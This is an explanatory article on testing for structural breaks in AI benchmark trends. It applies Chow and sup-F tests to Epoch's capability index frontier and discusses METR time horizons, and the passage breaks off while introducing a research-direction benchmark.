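# Testing for structural breaks in AI capability benchmark trends

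## What a benchmark trend is and what counts as a break in it

A structural break is a lasting change, at some date, in the level or slope of a trend. The term comes from econometrics, where a researcher might ask whether a country's growth rate shifted after an oil shock and stayed shifted. AI researchers now ask the same question about benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. The scores of successive AI models, plotted against their release dates, form a trend, and a lasting change in its slope means that progress on the benchmark has sped up or slowed down.

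One well-documented case comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and dates an acceleration to April 2024. How strongly such data can support this claim depends first on how researchers build the series.

### One point per model

A capability series plots each model's score against its release date. Most new models are not the best available when they are released. Some are cheap or small, and others come from developers who are catching up. Analysts who want to know how fast the limit of AI capability is moving therefore usually keep only the frontier series, which consists of the models that scored higher than every earlier model. Epoch AI started with 149 models and kept 17.

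The rule can exclude a model over a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 Pro entered the series in October 2025 with a score of 150.33, a third of a point above GPT-5. GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 a month later and was excluded, although the published interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.0 to 152.5. A frontier series also can never fall, and a model whose score is overestimated is more likely to enter it than an equally good model whose score is underestimated. After an overestimated model enters, later models are excluded until one beats its inflated score.

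### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark makes a short series. Early models all score near zero on it, and within a few years or even months the best models all score near the top, after which it can no longer separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark on one common scale. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks at once. The central equation is

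expected score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α a slope that belongs to the benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model should go from 39% to 59% as its ECI rises from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the same gain in ECI should take it from 25% to 72%.

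The stitching relies on models that took more than one test. Suppose models A and B took one test, and models B and C took another. B's two scores can be used to estimate how much harder the second test is, which puts A and C on the same scale. Ho and colleagues did this for 1,324 scores at once, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and gives a total of 264 models. One of the 59 is METR's time horizon, the other series that analysts use most, so agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures.

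The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't impose a straight line or a bend on the scores over time. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because one can shift or stretch the whole scale without changing any predicted benchmark score. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of ten points a year therefore means nothing on its own, but a relative change in the slope does indicate faster or slower progress, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't affect tests for a break, since doubling the scale, for example, doubles the slopes and the errors together. A non-linear change of scale can affect them, because it can straighten a bend or create one, and whether equal steps on the ECI are equal gains in capability is disputed.

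Epoch re-estimates all the scores jointly when new results arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly even without retesting. Epoch has also changed its estimation method. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November 2026 report on the move to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each score. The 17 frontier scores predate that move.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, measures capability by how long tasks take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed with a stated reliability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it.

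Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of them and then ran AI models about eight times on each task. For each model they fitted the curve

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

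where t is the human time for a task and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%. The fitted value of h is therefore the model's time horizon.

Horizons vary too widely to plot usefully on an ordinary axis. In METR's figures as Epoch AI reproduces them, GPT-2 has a horizon of 0.04 minutes, the GPT-4 of March 2023 about 5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, about 289 minutes. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals follows an ever steeper curve on an ordinary axis but a straight line on a logarithmic one, because each doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm. A logarithmic axis also suits the errors, which METR (2026) puts at a factor of about two in each direction, since it shows a factor of two up and a factor of two down as equal distances. The errors are larger for recent models such as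 Opus 4.5, which solve too much of the test suite for it to measure their horizons well.

Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date. With base-2 logarithms, the slope b is the number of doublings per year, and 1/b is the doubling time in years. They found a doubling time of 212 days over 2019–2025, or about 1.7 doublings a year (365/212). If the doubling time halves, the slope doubles, so a lasting change of pace appears as a bend in the log plot. Using 80% reliability instead of 50% made the horizons roughly five times shorter but barely changed the doubling time, which was 213 days.

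These points also change between editions. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a new task suite, and most of the new values fell inside the old confidence intervals.

### The straight line and its errors

The simplest description of either series is a straight line plus an error:

y = a + bt + error

Here y is the ECI score or the logarithm of the time horizon, t is the release date in years from some starting point, a is the level at that point, and b is the slope, or gain per year. The error covers whatever the line leaves out, from measurement noise to the peculiarities of one model. A residual is the difference between an observed y and the fitted line. The residual sum of squares (RSS) is the sum of the squared residuals, and the usual fitting method, ordinary least squares, chooses the a and b that minimize it.

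For Epoch's 17 frontier models, with time measured from Gopher's release, this gives a level of 108.0, a slope of 10.9 points a year and an RSS of 236.8. These figures and the residuals in the table are new calculations from Epoch's published scores.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Published interval | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 Dec 2021 | 104.03 | 82.3–109.5 | −3.9 |
| GLaM | 13 Dec 2021 | 109.02 | 89.1–116.2 | +0.9 |
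| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 Jan 2022 | 109.97 | 93.9–127.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 Mar 2022 | 118.62 | 104.3–122.2 | +7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.80 | 114.6–132.7 | +4.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.57 | 118.3–131.0 | −5.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.25 | 116.7–129.5 | −6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.33 | 117.9–130.6 | −6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.32 | 125.2–134.0 | −2.4 |
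| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.43 | 130.8–138.0 | −1.6 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.28 | 139.9–143.8 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 Apr 2025 | 144.03 | 141.1–146.3 | −0.2 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 146.76 | 143.9–148.9 | +2.3 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 148.75 | 146.9–153.7 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | none (fixed) | +2.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.33 | 148.0–152.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.99 | 151.5–158.4 | +3.1 |

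The residuals come in runs, with four models in a row above the line, then five below it, then nearly all the rest above it. Fitting a straight line to a series with a bend produces this pattern, but so does fitting one to a smooth curve. GPT-3.5 alone, almost eight points above the line, accounts for about a quarter of the RSS.

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically fall from the true value if the errors were drawn again. For the slope it is s / √Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ is the average date and s is the typical size of an error, √(RSS / (n − 2)) for n models. With 17 models, s is about 4 points and the standard error of the slope is about 0.7 points a year. Smaller errors or a longer span of dates would reduce it. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and have equal variance. If the variance differs between observations or periods, the errors are heteroskedastic,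 which may well be the case here because the interval is 27 points wide for Gopher and 4 for o1.

In a test that starts by assuming there is no break, a p-value of 0.03 means that a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur 3% of the time if one straight line with random errors had produced the data. People often mistake the p-value for the probability that there was no break.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating an analysis on many resampled or simulated data sets and measuring how much the results vary. To see how much its trend depends on which models happen to be in the data, Epoch drew new samples from its list of models, allowing repeats, and rebuilt the frontier each time. Kwa and colleagues at METR tested how much their trend depends on which tasks the models faced. They resampled groups of related tasks, then tasks, then individual runs, 10,000 times,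 and got a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time. They trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any one model, because an easy batch of tasks raises every model's horizon together.

### Jumps, kinks and curves

A trend can change in several ways, with different consequences for what comes next. In the invented data below, every series with a break follows the same line for its first four periods, rising by 2 per period.

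| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Jump in level | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Kink | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| Jump and change of slope | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 25 | 29 | 33 | 37 |
| Smooth acceleration | 10 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 16 | 19 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 31 |

After a jump in level the series is 5 points higher than it would have been, and it stays 5 points higher, because the slope is still 2. A technique that improves every later model once, by a fixed amount, would look like this. In a kink the slope changes but the two lines meet, so the level does not jump. The gain over the old trend is only 2 points in period 5 but 8 by period 8, and it keeps growing. The fourth series has both changes. All three fit one formula,

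y = a + bt + c·J + d·K + error

where J is 0 up to the break date and 1 after it, and K is 0 up to the break date and counts the time elapsed since then. The jump is c and the change of slope is d. The break date, period 4 in the table, is either fixed in advance or estimated from the data.

The smooth acceleration has no break date, because its increments grow by half a point every period, from 1.5 at the start to 4.5 at the end. Yet it always stays within 1.5 points of the kink. With errors of about 4 points, like those around the single line through Epoch's frontier, eight observations would not be enough to distinguish the two. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves, some with breaks and some without, and compares how well each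 predicts data left out of the fit.

### Few points, unevenly spaced

A frontier series has tens of points at most, spaced irregularly because they depend on when developers release models, while an economist looking for a break in quarterly output may have two hundred evenly spaced observations. Four of Epoch's 17 records fall within the first 14 weeks. Only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were added in the next two years, and the other 11 came between April 2024 and November 2025. Any estimate of the early slope therefore depends heavily on a cluster of old models with very wide uncertainty intervals. Restoring the models that set no records would add points, but the trend would then describe the typical new model rather than the best one.

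People also tend to ask about a break soon after it may have happened, when there is the least data after it. At the end of 2024, the series contained five records set after 8 April 2024, the date Epoch later picked for the break. The newest scores can also be the least reliable, as with METR's time horizons for models that can complete nearly all of its tasks.

A forecaster has to choose whether to extrapolate the whole series or only its recent part. The single line through all 17 models rises by about 11 points a year, while Epoch's estimate for the period since April 2024 is about 15. After two years, the two forecasts would differ by 8 or 9 points. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so this gap would be more than one and a half doublings. Ho and colleagues found that a line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated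 the following year's models. However, the recent part includes fewer models, so its slope is less certain, and a run of good releases can be mistaken for a new trend.

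## The Chow test when the break date is fixed in advance

A forecaster who suspects a break can use the Chow test to compare one line through all the points with two separate lines, one before a chosen date and one from that date on. The analyst fixes the date first, for reasons unrelated to the scores, and then calculates whether two lines fit better than one by more than chance would explain.

The test is named after the economist Gregory Chow. In *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, Chow (1960) considered a researcher who has estimated a regression and wants to know whether new observations belong to it. Hansen (1992) traces the underlying arithmetic to the analysis of covariance, a method dating back to Ronald Fisher in 1922, and describes Chow as apparently the first to apply it to stability over time. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chow Test*,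 students in the 1960s found the paper hard to understand, and the test became widely used after the MIT economist Franklin Fisher showed in 1970 that it was an ordinary F test. Chow's paper also contains a predictive test, which works even when there are too few new observations to fit a second line.

### One line against two

The calculation takes three regressions. The analyst fits one line to all n observations and notes its RSS, then fits one line to the observations before the date and another to those from the date on, and adds the RSS of these two. The test statistic is

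F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / k] / [RSS of two lines / (n − 2k)]

where k is the number of coefficients in each line. A straight line has a level and a slope, so k = 2.

Two lines can never fit worse than one, because both could match the single line, so a fall in the RSS is not enough to show a break. The numerator of F is the fall in the RSS per extra coefficient. The denominator estimates the variance of a single error by dividing the RSS of the two-line fit by its degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients (here n − 4). If there is no break, each extra coefficient still lowers the RSS by about one error variance on average, because it fits noise. The numerator and denominator are then about equal, and F is usually near 1. A real break makes the numerator larger.

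To reject the single line, F must exceed 1 by a margin that depends on n. If there is no break, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, F follows the F distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom. The 5% critical value is the value that F would exceed 5% of the time under these conditions, so an analyst who rejects the single line whenever F is above it will report a break in 5% of the series that have none.

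For straight lines the p-value has a formula short enough for a pocket calculator:

p = (RSS of two lines / RSS of one line)^((n − 4)/2)

The shorter the series, the more the two lines must reduce the RSS to reach p = 0.05. The required reduction is 3% with 200 observations, 21% with 30, 37% with 17, and 78% with 8.

### The frontier series split at September 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and with the leading developers' growing focus on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The release date is therefore a natural break date to test.

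Nine of the 17 frontier models, from Gopher to Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out before that day. The other eight run from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro. Only o1-mini represents the September release, because it scored higher than o1-preview (136.43 versus 135.24). The fits below and the other calculations in this section are new and use Epoch's published scores.

| Fit | Models | ECI on the line at 12 Sept 2024 | Points per year | RSS | Typical error |
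|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 17 | 138.0 | 10.9 | 236.8 | 4.0 |
| Before the date | 9 | 132.9 | 8.3 | 122.9 | 4.2 |
| From the date on | 8 | 137.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.3 |

The two separate lines together leave an RSS of 122.9 + 10.1 = 133.0, so

F = [(236.8 − 133.0) / 2] / [133.0 / 13] = 51.9 / 10.2 = 5.1

The 5% critical value with 2 and 13 degrees of freedom is 3.81, and the p-value is (133.0/236.8)^6.5, or 0.023. The test rejects a single line for the whole period at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, where the critical value is 6.70.

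The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, was that the two lines have the same level and the same slope. Rejecting it means that the level, the slope or both changed. The rejection doesn't by itself show a significant acceleration, even though the slope after the date is about 60% higher than the slope before it.

### A jump, a change of slope, or both

A single regression can estimate the jump and the change of slope separately. The textbook chapter *Nonstationarity II* adds to the equation a dummy variable, which is 0 before the break date and 1 after it, and the product of the dummy with each explanatory variable. For a straight line, this gives the earlier formula y = a + bt + c·J + d·K + error, with the dummy as J and the time since the break date as K. Here, models released on the break date count as coming after it. The Chow test is an F test of whether the jump c and the change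 of slope d are both zero. It gives the same F statistic as the three separate regressions. Gould, in *Computing the Chow statistic*, checked this on 180 simulated observations and got an F of 5.01 both ways.

Analysts often multiply the dummy by t instead of by K. This changes neither the fit nor F, but the coefficient on the dummy becomes the gap between the two lines at t = 0, a date the analyst chooses. With time measured from Gopher's release in December 2021, the coefficient is −9.8 because the steeper line, extended back almost three years before its first observation, falls below the old one. This can look like a large drop in capability, but at the break date the new line is 4.7 points above the old one.

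The t test for each coefficient divides the estimate by its standard error. The standard errors here use a single error variance, 10.2, for both sides of the break. The 5% critical value with 13 degrees of freedom is 2.16.

The slope rises by 5.2 points a year, with a standard error of 3.2 (t = 1.6, p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a slowdown of 1.7 points a year to an acceleration of 12.2. The jump of 4.7 points has a standard error of 3.0 (t = 1.6, p = 0.14). The joint test rejects a single line, although neither change is significant on its own.

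This happens because each t test leaves the other coefficient free. The test on the slope compares two unrelated lines with two parallel lines that have a gap between them. The test on the jump compares the same two unrelated lines with two lines that meet at the break date. Neither of them uses the single straight line as the alternative, and the single line is the one that fits badly:

| Model | Coefficients | RSS | F against one line | 5% critical value |
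|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 236.8 | – | – |
| Jump only (parallel lines) | 3 | 160.6 | 6.6 | 4.60 |
| Kink only (lines meet) | 3 | 158.8 | 6.9 | 4.60 |
| Jump and change of slope | 4 | 133.0 | 5.1 | 3.81 |

Allowing only a jump or only a change in slope achieves about three quarters of the reduction in RSS that allowing both does. Once the regression includes one, adding the other improves the fit little. The eight later models lie above the extrapolated earlier trend, but the series is too short to determine whether a jump or a steeper slope explains this.

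The kink row uses a version of the test with one restriction. Because the lines have to meet, the only extra coefficient is d, and the statistic becomes

F = (RSS of one line − RSS of kink) / [RSS of kink / (n − 3)]

with 1 and n − 3 degrees of freedom. Here it is 78.1/11.3 = 6.9, which is significant at 5%, with p = 0.02. The same data therefore give a significant change of slope or an insignificant one, depending on whether the analyst allows for a jump. The kink model attributes the whole difference between the earlier and later models to the slope, so it also estimates a larger change, from 9.1 points a year to 16.8.

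Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, distinguishes a full break, in which all the coefficients change, from a partial break, in which some stay the same. A partial break leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, which helps with only 17 observations, but the restriction needs a justification from outside the data. If reasoning models were a one-time improvement that carried over to every later model, the parallel lines are the right description, and progress has continued at 8.8 points a year after a jump of 7.1 points. If they introduced a way of training that keeps producing gains as developers put more into it, the kink is more plausible, and progress now runs at almost twice that rate. The two models fit about equally well, with an RSS of 160.6 and 158.8, so choosing between them depends mostly on a view about how AI training works.

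### Was the date chosen without looking?

The critical value of 3.81 is correct only if the scores had no influence on the choice of date. Hansen gives the oil shock of 1974 as an example where the data did influence the choice. Economists picked out 1974 because output slowed in many countries after it, so the usual critical values do not apply to a Chow test at that date.

The release of o1-preview has the same problem. OpenAI presented it as a new kind of system, which is a reason to choose the date regardless of later scores. But many models have come with such announcements, and analysts remember this one partly because scores rose quickly afterwards. Someone who had specified the test in September 2024 and waited fourteen months for the data could use 3.81 as the critical value. Anyone choosing the date today has seen a plot of the scores, and if the plot influenced the choice, the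 correct critical value is higher.

Hansen also mentions avoiding the dating problem by splitting the sample at an arbitrary point, such as the middle. He expects this to have poor power against many breaks, since the true date may be far from the middle. The most even split of 17 models is nine and eight, so an analyst who had never heard of o1 could have run this same test by cutting the series in half. This gives only a little reassurance that the result doesn't depend on a carefully picked date, because the analyst would also have had to choose that rule in advance.

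Even with a properly chosen date, a rejection doesn't show that the change happened then. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that it may reflect a change at a different date. In their example, economists tested whether the Federal Reserve set interest rates differently under different chairmen. A shift in the middle of one chairman's term could make the split between two chairmen look significant. Similarly, a change in April 2024, where Epoch's own fit puts the break, could produce a rejection in September, because most of the models on each side of the September split would be on the same side of an April split. The F of 5.1 is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models caused the change.

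### Are the errors equal and independent?

The pooled error variance of 10.2 describes neither side well. The error variance is 122.9/7 = 17.6 for the nine earlier models and 10.1/6 = 1.7 for the eight later ones, a ratio of more than ten to one. The Goldfeld–Quandt test, the usual check for equal variances, compares this ratio with an F distribution. The 5% critical value with 7 and 6 degrees of freedom is 4.21, so the example clearly violates the equal-variance assumption. SHAZAM's *The Chow Test*, a guide to an econometrics program, splits 21 observations to look for a change during the Reagan–Bush presidencies and gets a ratio of 0.75, which is no cause for concern.

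Three models account for 86% of the early RSS. Gopher is 5.9 points below the fitted line, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 6.5 and 5.4 points above it. Two of the three date from before 2023, a period for which Epoch advises caution.

Pooling the variances affects the standard errors more than the fitted lines. Gould simulated data in which one group's errors were four times as large as the other's. In the group with smaller errors, one coefficient has a standard error of 0.64 when he fits that group alone and 1.73 in the combined regression, although the estimate is 3.59 both times. Likewise, the later slope in the frontier series has a standard error of 1.2 points a year when the eight later models are fitted alone and 3.0 with the pooled variance. Much of the uncertainty that makes the change of slope insignificant therefore comes from applying the errors of Gopher and GPT-3.5 to models such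 as o3 and GPT-5. The change is significant in a slope test that gives each side of the break its own variance.

The errors are probably not independent either. The residuals on the early side come in runs: three models below the line, two above, three below and one above. Nine points are too few to prove dependence, but there are other reasons to expect it. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a mistake about the difficulty of one benchmark shifts the score of every model tested on it. Some of the later models are also closely related, such as o3 and o3-pro or GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and may share whatever makes their scores unusual. The frontier rule also creates dependence, because one overestimated score affects which later models are included. When neighbouring errors are similar, a few high scores in a row can look like a change of trend, and the test finds a break in more than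 5% of series that have none.

### Is each side a straight line?

After the break date, the frontier is close to straight, with no model more than 1.7 points from the fitted line. Before it, the frontier rose from 104.0 to 118.6 in the 14 weeks between Gopher and GPT-3.5, then took more than two years to gain another 14 points. The earlier slope of 8.3 points a year therefore averages a steep start, which may be an artefact of poorly measured models, and a much flatter stretch.

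When the four models from before 2023 are left out of the fit, the slope before September 2024 falls from 8.3 to 3.1 points a year, and F rises from 5.1 to 18, against a critical value of 4.26. The change of slope becomes significant on its own, with t = 4.4 and the variances still pooled. Epoch likewise reports that its conclusions do not change substantially without the pre-2023 data. Removing the least reliable scores therefore strengthens the evidence for some kind of change, but it also alters the estimated size of that change. The later slope is 1.6 times the earlier one with those four models and 4.3 times without them. The lower early slope rests on GPT-4 in March 2023 and four models released within three months of each other in 2024, so an error of a few points in GPT-4's score would change it considerably.

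The Chow test can also reject a single line when the trend is curved but has no break. If capabilities had accelerated smoothly throughout, a line fitted to the earlier models would be flatter than one fitted to the later models, and with enough data the test would reject the single line at any date near the middle.

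## Testing when the break date is unknown

People who ask whether AI progress has sped up usually have a plot of the trend but no particular break date in mind. They can still use the Chow test by calculating F for a break at every possible date and keeping the largest value. The economist Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, the same year as Chow's paper. According to Hansen, researchers made little use of it for the next three decades because nobody had worked out how large the largest F tends to be in a series with no break.

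### Why the ordinary table gives false breaks

When an analyst tests one date, the ordinary 5% critical value produces a false alarm in 5% of series without a break. Epoch's 17-model frontier has 12 release dates that leave at least three models on each side. If the 12 tests were independent, at least one would produce a false alarm in 46% of series without a break (1 − 0.95^12). The true rate is lower because the tests overlap, since moving the date by one release moves only one model to the other side, but it is still several times 5%.

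The usual derivation of the F distribution assumes that the break date is known in advance. An analyst who estimates the date is fitting a parameter that has no meaning under the null hypothesis, because a series with no break has no break date. The largest F statistic across the candidate dates therefore follows a different distribution.

Choosing an event as the break date after looking at the plot has the same fault, because the analyst has already searched the dates by eye. If the plot suggested September 2024, the analyst has to compare that date's F of 5.1 with the largest F that a search would produce in a stable series.

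### Scanning the frontier series

The sup-F statistic ("sup" is short for supremum) is the largest Chow F over all candidate dates, excluding those too close to either end of the series. The analyst only needs to check release dates, because F changes only when a model moves from one side of the candidate date to the other.

Trimming means excluding candidate break dates near either end of the sample. A line fits any two models perfectly, whatever they scored, so a date with only two models on one side provides almost no evidence about a change of trend. Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15% of observations. For 17 models, 15% is 2.55, which rounds up to three. The table gives a new calculation from Epoch's published scores, with at least three models on each side of the break.

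| First model after the break | Release | Models before / after | RSS of two lines | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 3 / 14 | 226.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 4 / 13 | 148.8 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 5 / 12 | 87.0 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 6 / 11 | 134.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7 / 10 | 137.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 8 / 9 | 128.4 | 5.5 |
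| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 9 / 8 | 133.0 | 5.1 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 10 / 7 | 139.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Apr 2025 | 11 / 6 | 169.2 | 2.6 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 12 / 5 | 175.2 | 2.3 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 13 / 4 | 197.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 14 / 3 | 215.9 | 0.6 |

The F-statistics for six of the 12 dates are clearly above the ordinary critical value of 3.81, and the one for GPT-4's date is just above it. September 2024 does not stand out. The largest F-statistic, the sup-F, is 11.2, for a break at Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

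The large F is evidence against one straight line, but it isn't evidence that progress was faster after February 2024 than in 2022. The two lines rise at almost the same rate, 14.6 points a year before the break date and 16.0 after it, but they differ in level. Extended to the day Claude 3 Opus came out, the early line reaches 141, while the later line starts at 127. A frontier series cannot fall, so this 14-point drop is a product of the fit. The early line gets its slope from four models released within 14 weeks and from GPT-4 a year later. The series then has no new record for almost a year, and the large F reflects this pause.

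Without the four models from before 2023, whose scores Epoch trusts least, the largest F moves to Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and rises to 46.5. The slope there goes from 1.7 to 14.0 points a year, with an upward jump of 5.3 points, which is an acceleration by any reading. The conclusion that something changed survives the removal of these four models, but the date and the kind of change do not. (Epoch's own estimate, April 2024, comes from a different model in which the two lines have to meet.)

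Trimming also affects the result. An analyst who required at least six models on each side of the break would not have tested February 2024, and the largest F would have been 5.5. The analyst has to choose the trimming rule before the scan for the same reason that they have to choose the date before a Chow test.

### How large is a large sup-F?

The econometrician Donald Andrews gave the general solution in 1993, according to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018). He derived the distribution of the maximum test statistic for long series and simulated its critical values. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) corrected the critical values for regressions with eight coefficients, which had been too small, and recomputed the rest with 100,000 simulations instead of 10,000. The values below are for two coefficients,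 a level and a slope.

| Share trimmed from each end | 10% | 5% | 1% | 5% value as an F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (one date, no search) | 4.61 | 5.97 | 9.23 | 2.99 |
| 30% | 8.62 | 10.34 | 14.10 | 5.17 |
| 15% | 10.00 | 11.72 | 15.56 | 5.86 |
| 5% | 11.08 | 12.80 | 16.57 | 6.40 |

The middle columns give critical values for the Wald statistic, which equals F times the number of coefficients that may change. A straight line has two coefficients, so dividing these values by two gives the critical values for F. Trimming 50% from each end leaves only the midpoint, so that row contains the ordinary critical values for a long series. Searching the middle 70% of the dates roughly doubles the 5% critical value. Searching closer to the ends raises it further, since each additional date is another chance for a false alarm. Heavier trimming lowers the critical value but excludes early and late breaks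 from the search. Hansen points out that forecasters care most about the end of the sample, where these tests have little power.

A kink changes only one coefficient, and its 5% critical value with 15% trimming is 8.68, compared with 3.79 for a date fixed in advance. The kink at September 2024 had an F of 6.9 in the previous section, which is significant if the date was fixed in advance but not if it was found by searching. The F of 5.1 for two separate lines also falls short of the 5.86 needed at the 5% level after a search. The sup-F of 11.2 exceeds even the 1% critical value, which is 7.78 as an F.

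These comparisons are only rough, because Andrews's values are valid only under two conditions that a benchmark trend does not meet. The first is that the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that their distribution stays the same over time, but the explanatory variable in a benchmark trend is the release date, which only increases. The second is that the series is long, and even two hundred observations can be too few. Hansen tested a regression for US output growth with seven coefficients on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and got a largest Wald statistic of 27. The p-value was 0.008 under Andrews's distribution, but 0.106 when Hansen simulated the distribution for that data set. He warns that the test rejects far too often in small samples. Epoch's frontier has about eight observations per coefficient, compared with nearly thirty in the output regression.

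A cruder calculation avoids both conditions. The chance that at least one of 12 tests exceeds some value cannot be larger than the sum of the 12 separate chances. The ordinary p-value for an F of 11.2 with 2 and 13 degrees of freedom is 0.0015, so the p-value for the maximum is at most 12 × 0.0015 = 0.018. For September 2024, the ordinary p-value is 0.023 and the upper bound is 0.28. These bounds hold for any set of release dates and any number of models, but they require errors that are normal, independent and equally variable. Epoch's errors before September 2024 had about ten times the variance of the later ones, which makes the 0.018 bound less reliable.

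### A critical value from simulation

Simulation is better suited to a short series with a trend because it can use the actual release dates and number of models. In a bootstrap, the analyst makes many artificial series with no break, runs the complete search on each, and checks how often the largest F is at least as large as the one from the real series.

1. Fit one straight line to the real series, and keep the fitted value and the residual for each model.
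2. Scan the real series with a fixed trimming rule and record the sup-F.
3. Make an artificial series. Keep every release date, and give each model its fitted value plus a residual drawn at random, with replacement, from the whole set.
4. Scan the artificial series with the same trimming rule and record its sup-F, wherever it occurs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times.
6. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose sup-F is at least as large as the real one. The 5% critical value is the value that the top 5% of them exceed.

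Step 4 corrects for the search over break dates. Testing each artificial series only at the break date found in the real series would simulate an ordinary Chow test and give roughly the ordinary critical value.

F depends on how the residuals are distributed and where in the series they fall, but not on their overall size, because it is a ratio and doubling all of them leaves it unchanged. Drawing the residuals at random assumes that any model could have had any other model's error. In Epoch's frontier, this could give GPT-5 an error as large as GPT-3.5's, although the recent scores are much more precise. Random drawing also breaks up any runs of similar errors, so if neighbouring models tend to have errors with the same sign, the artificial series lack this pattern and the p-value is too small. Other bootstraps, such as the one Hansen used for US output, keep each error's size at its own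 date.

### TasteVal: a break in one measure but not in another

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) applied this procedure to *TasteVal*, a new benchmark of how well AI models direct research on eight machine-learning problems. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Human experts attempted the same problems with the same coding agent, and the best attempt on each problem is the baseline.

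Jaffe and Sherburn calculated two scores from these runs. The compute multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same result. A model that reaches that result in 20 hours when the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares the final results, regardless of how much computing they took. On this scale, the expert scores 1 and a deliberately weak solution scores 0.

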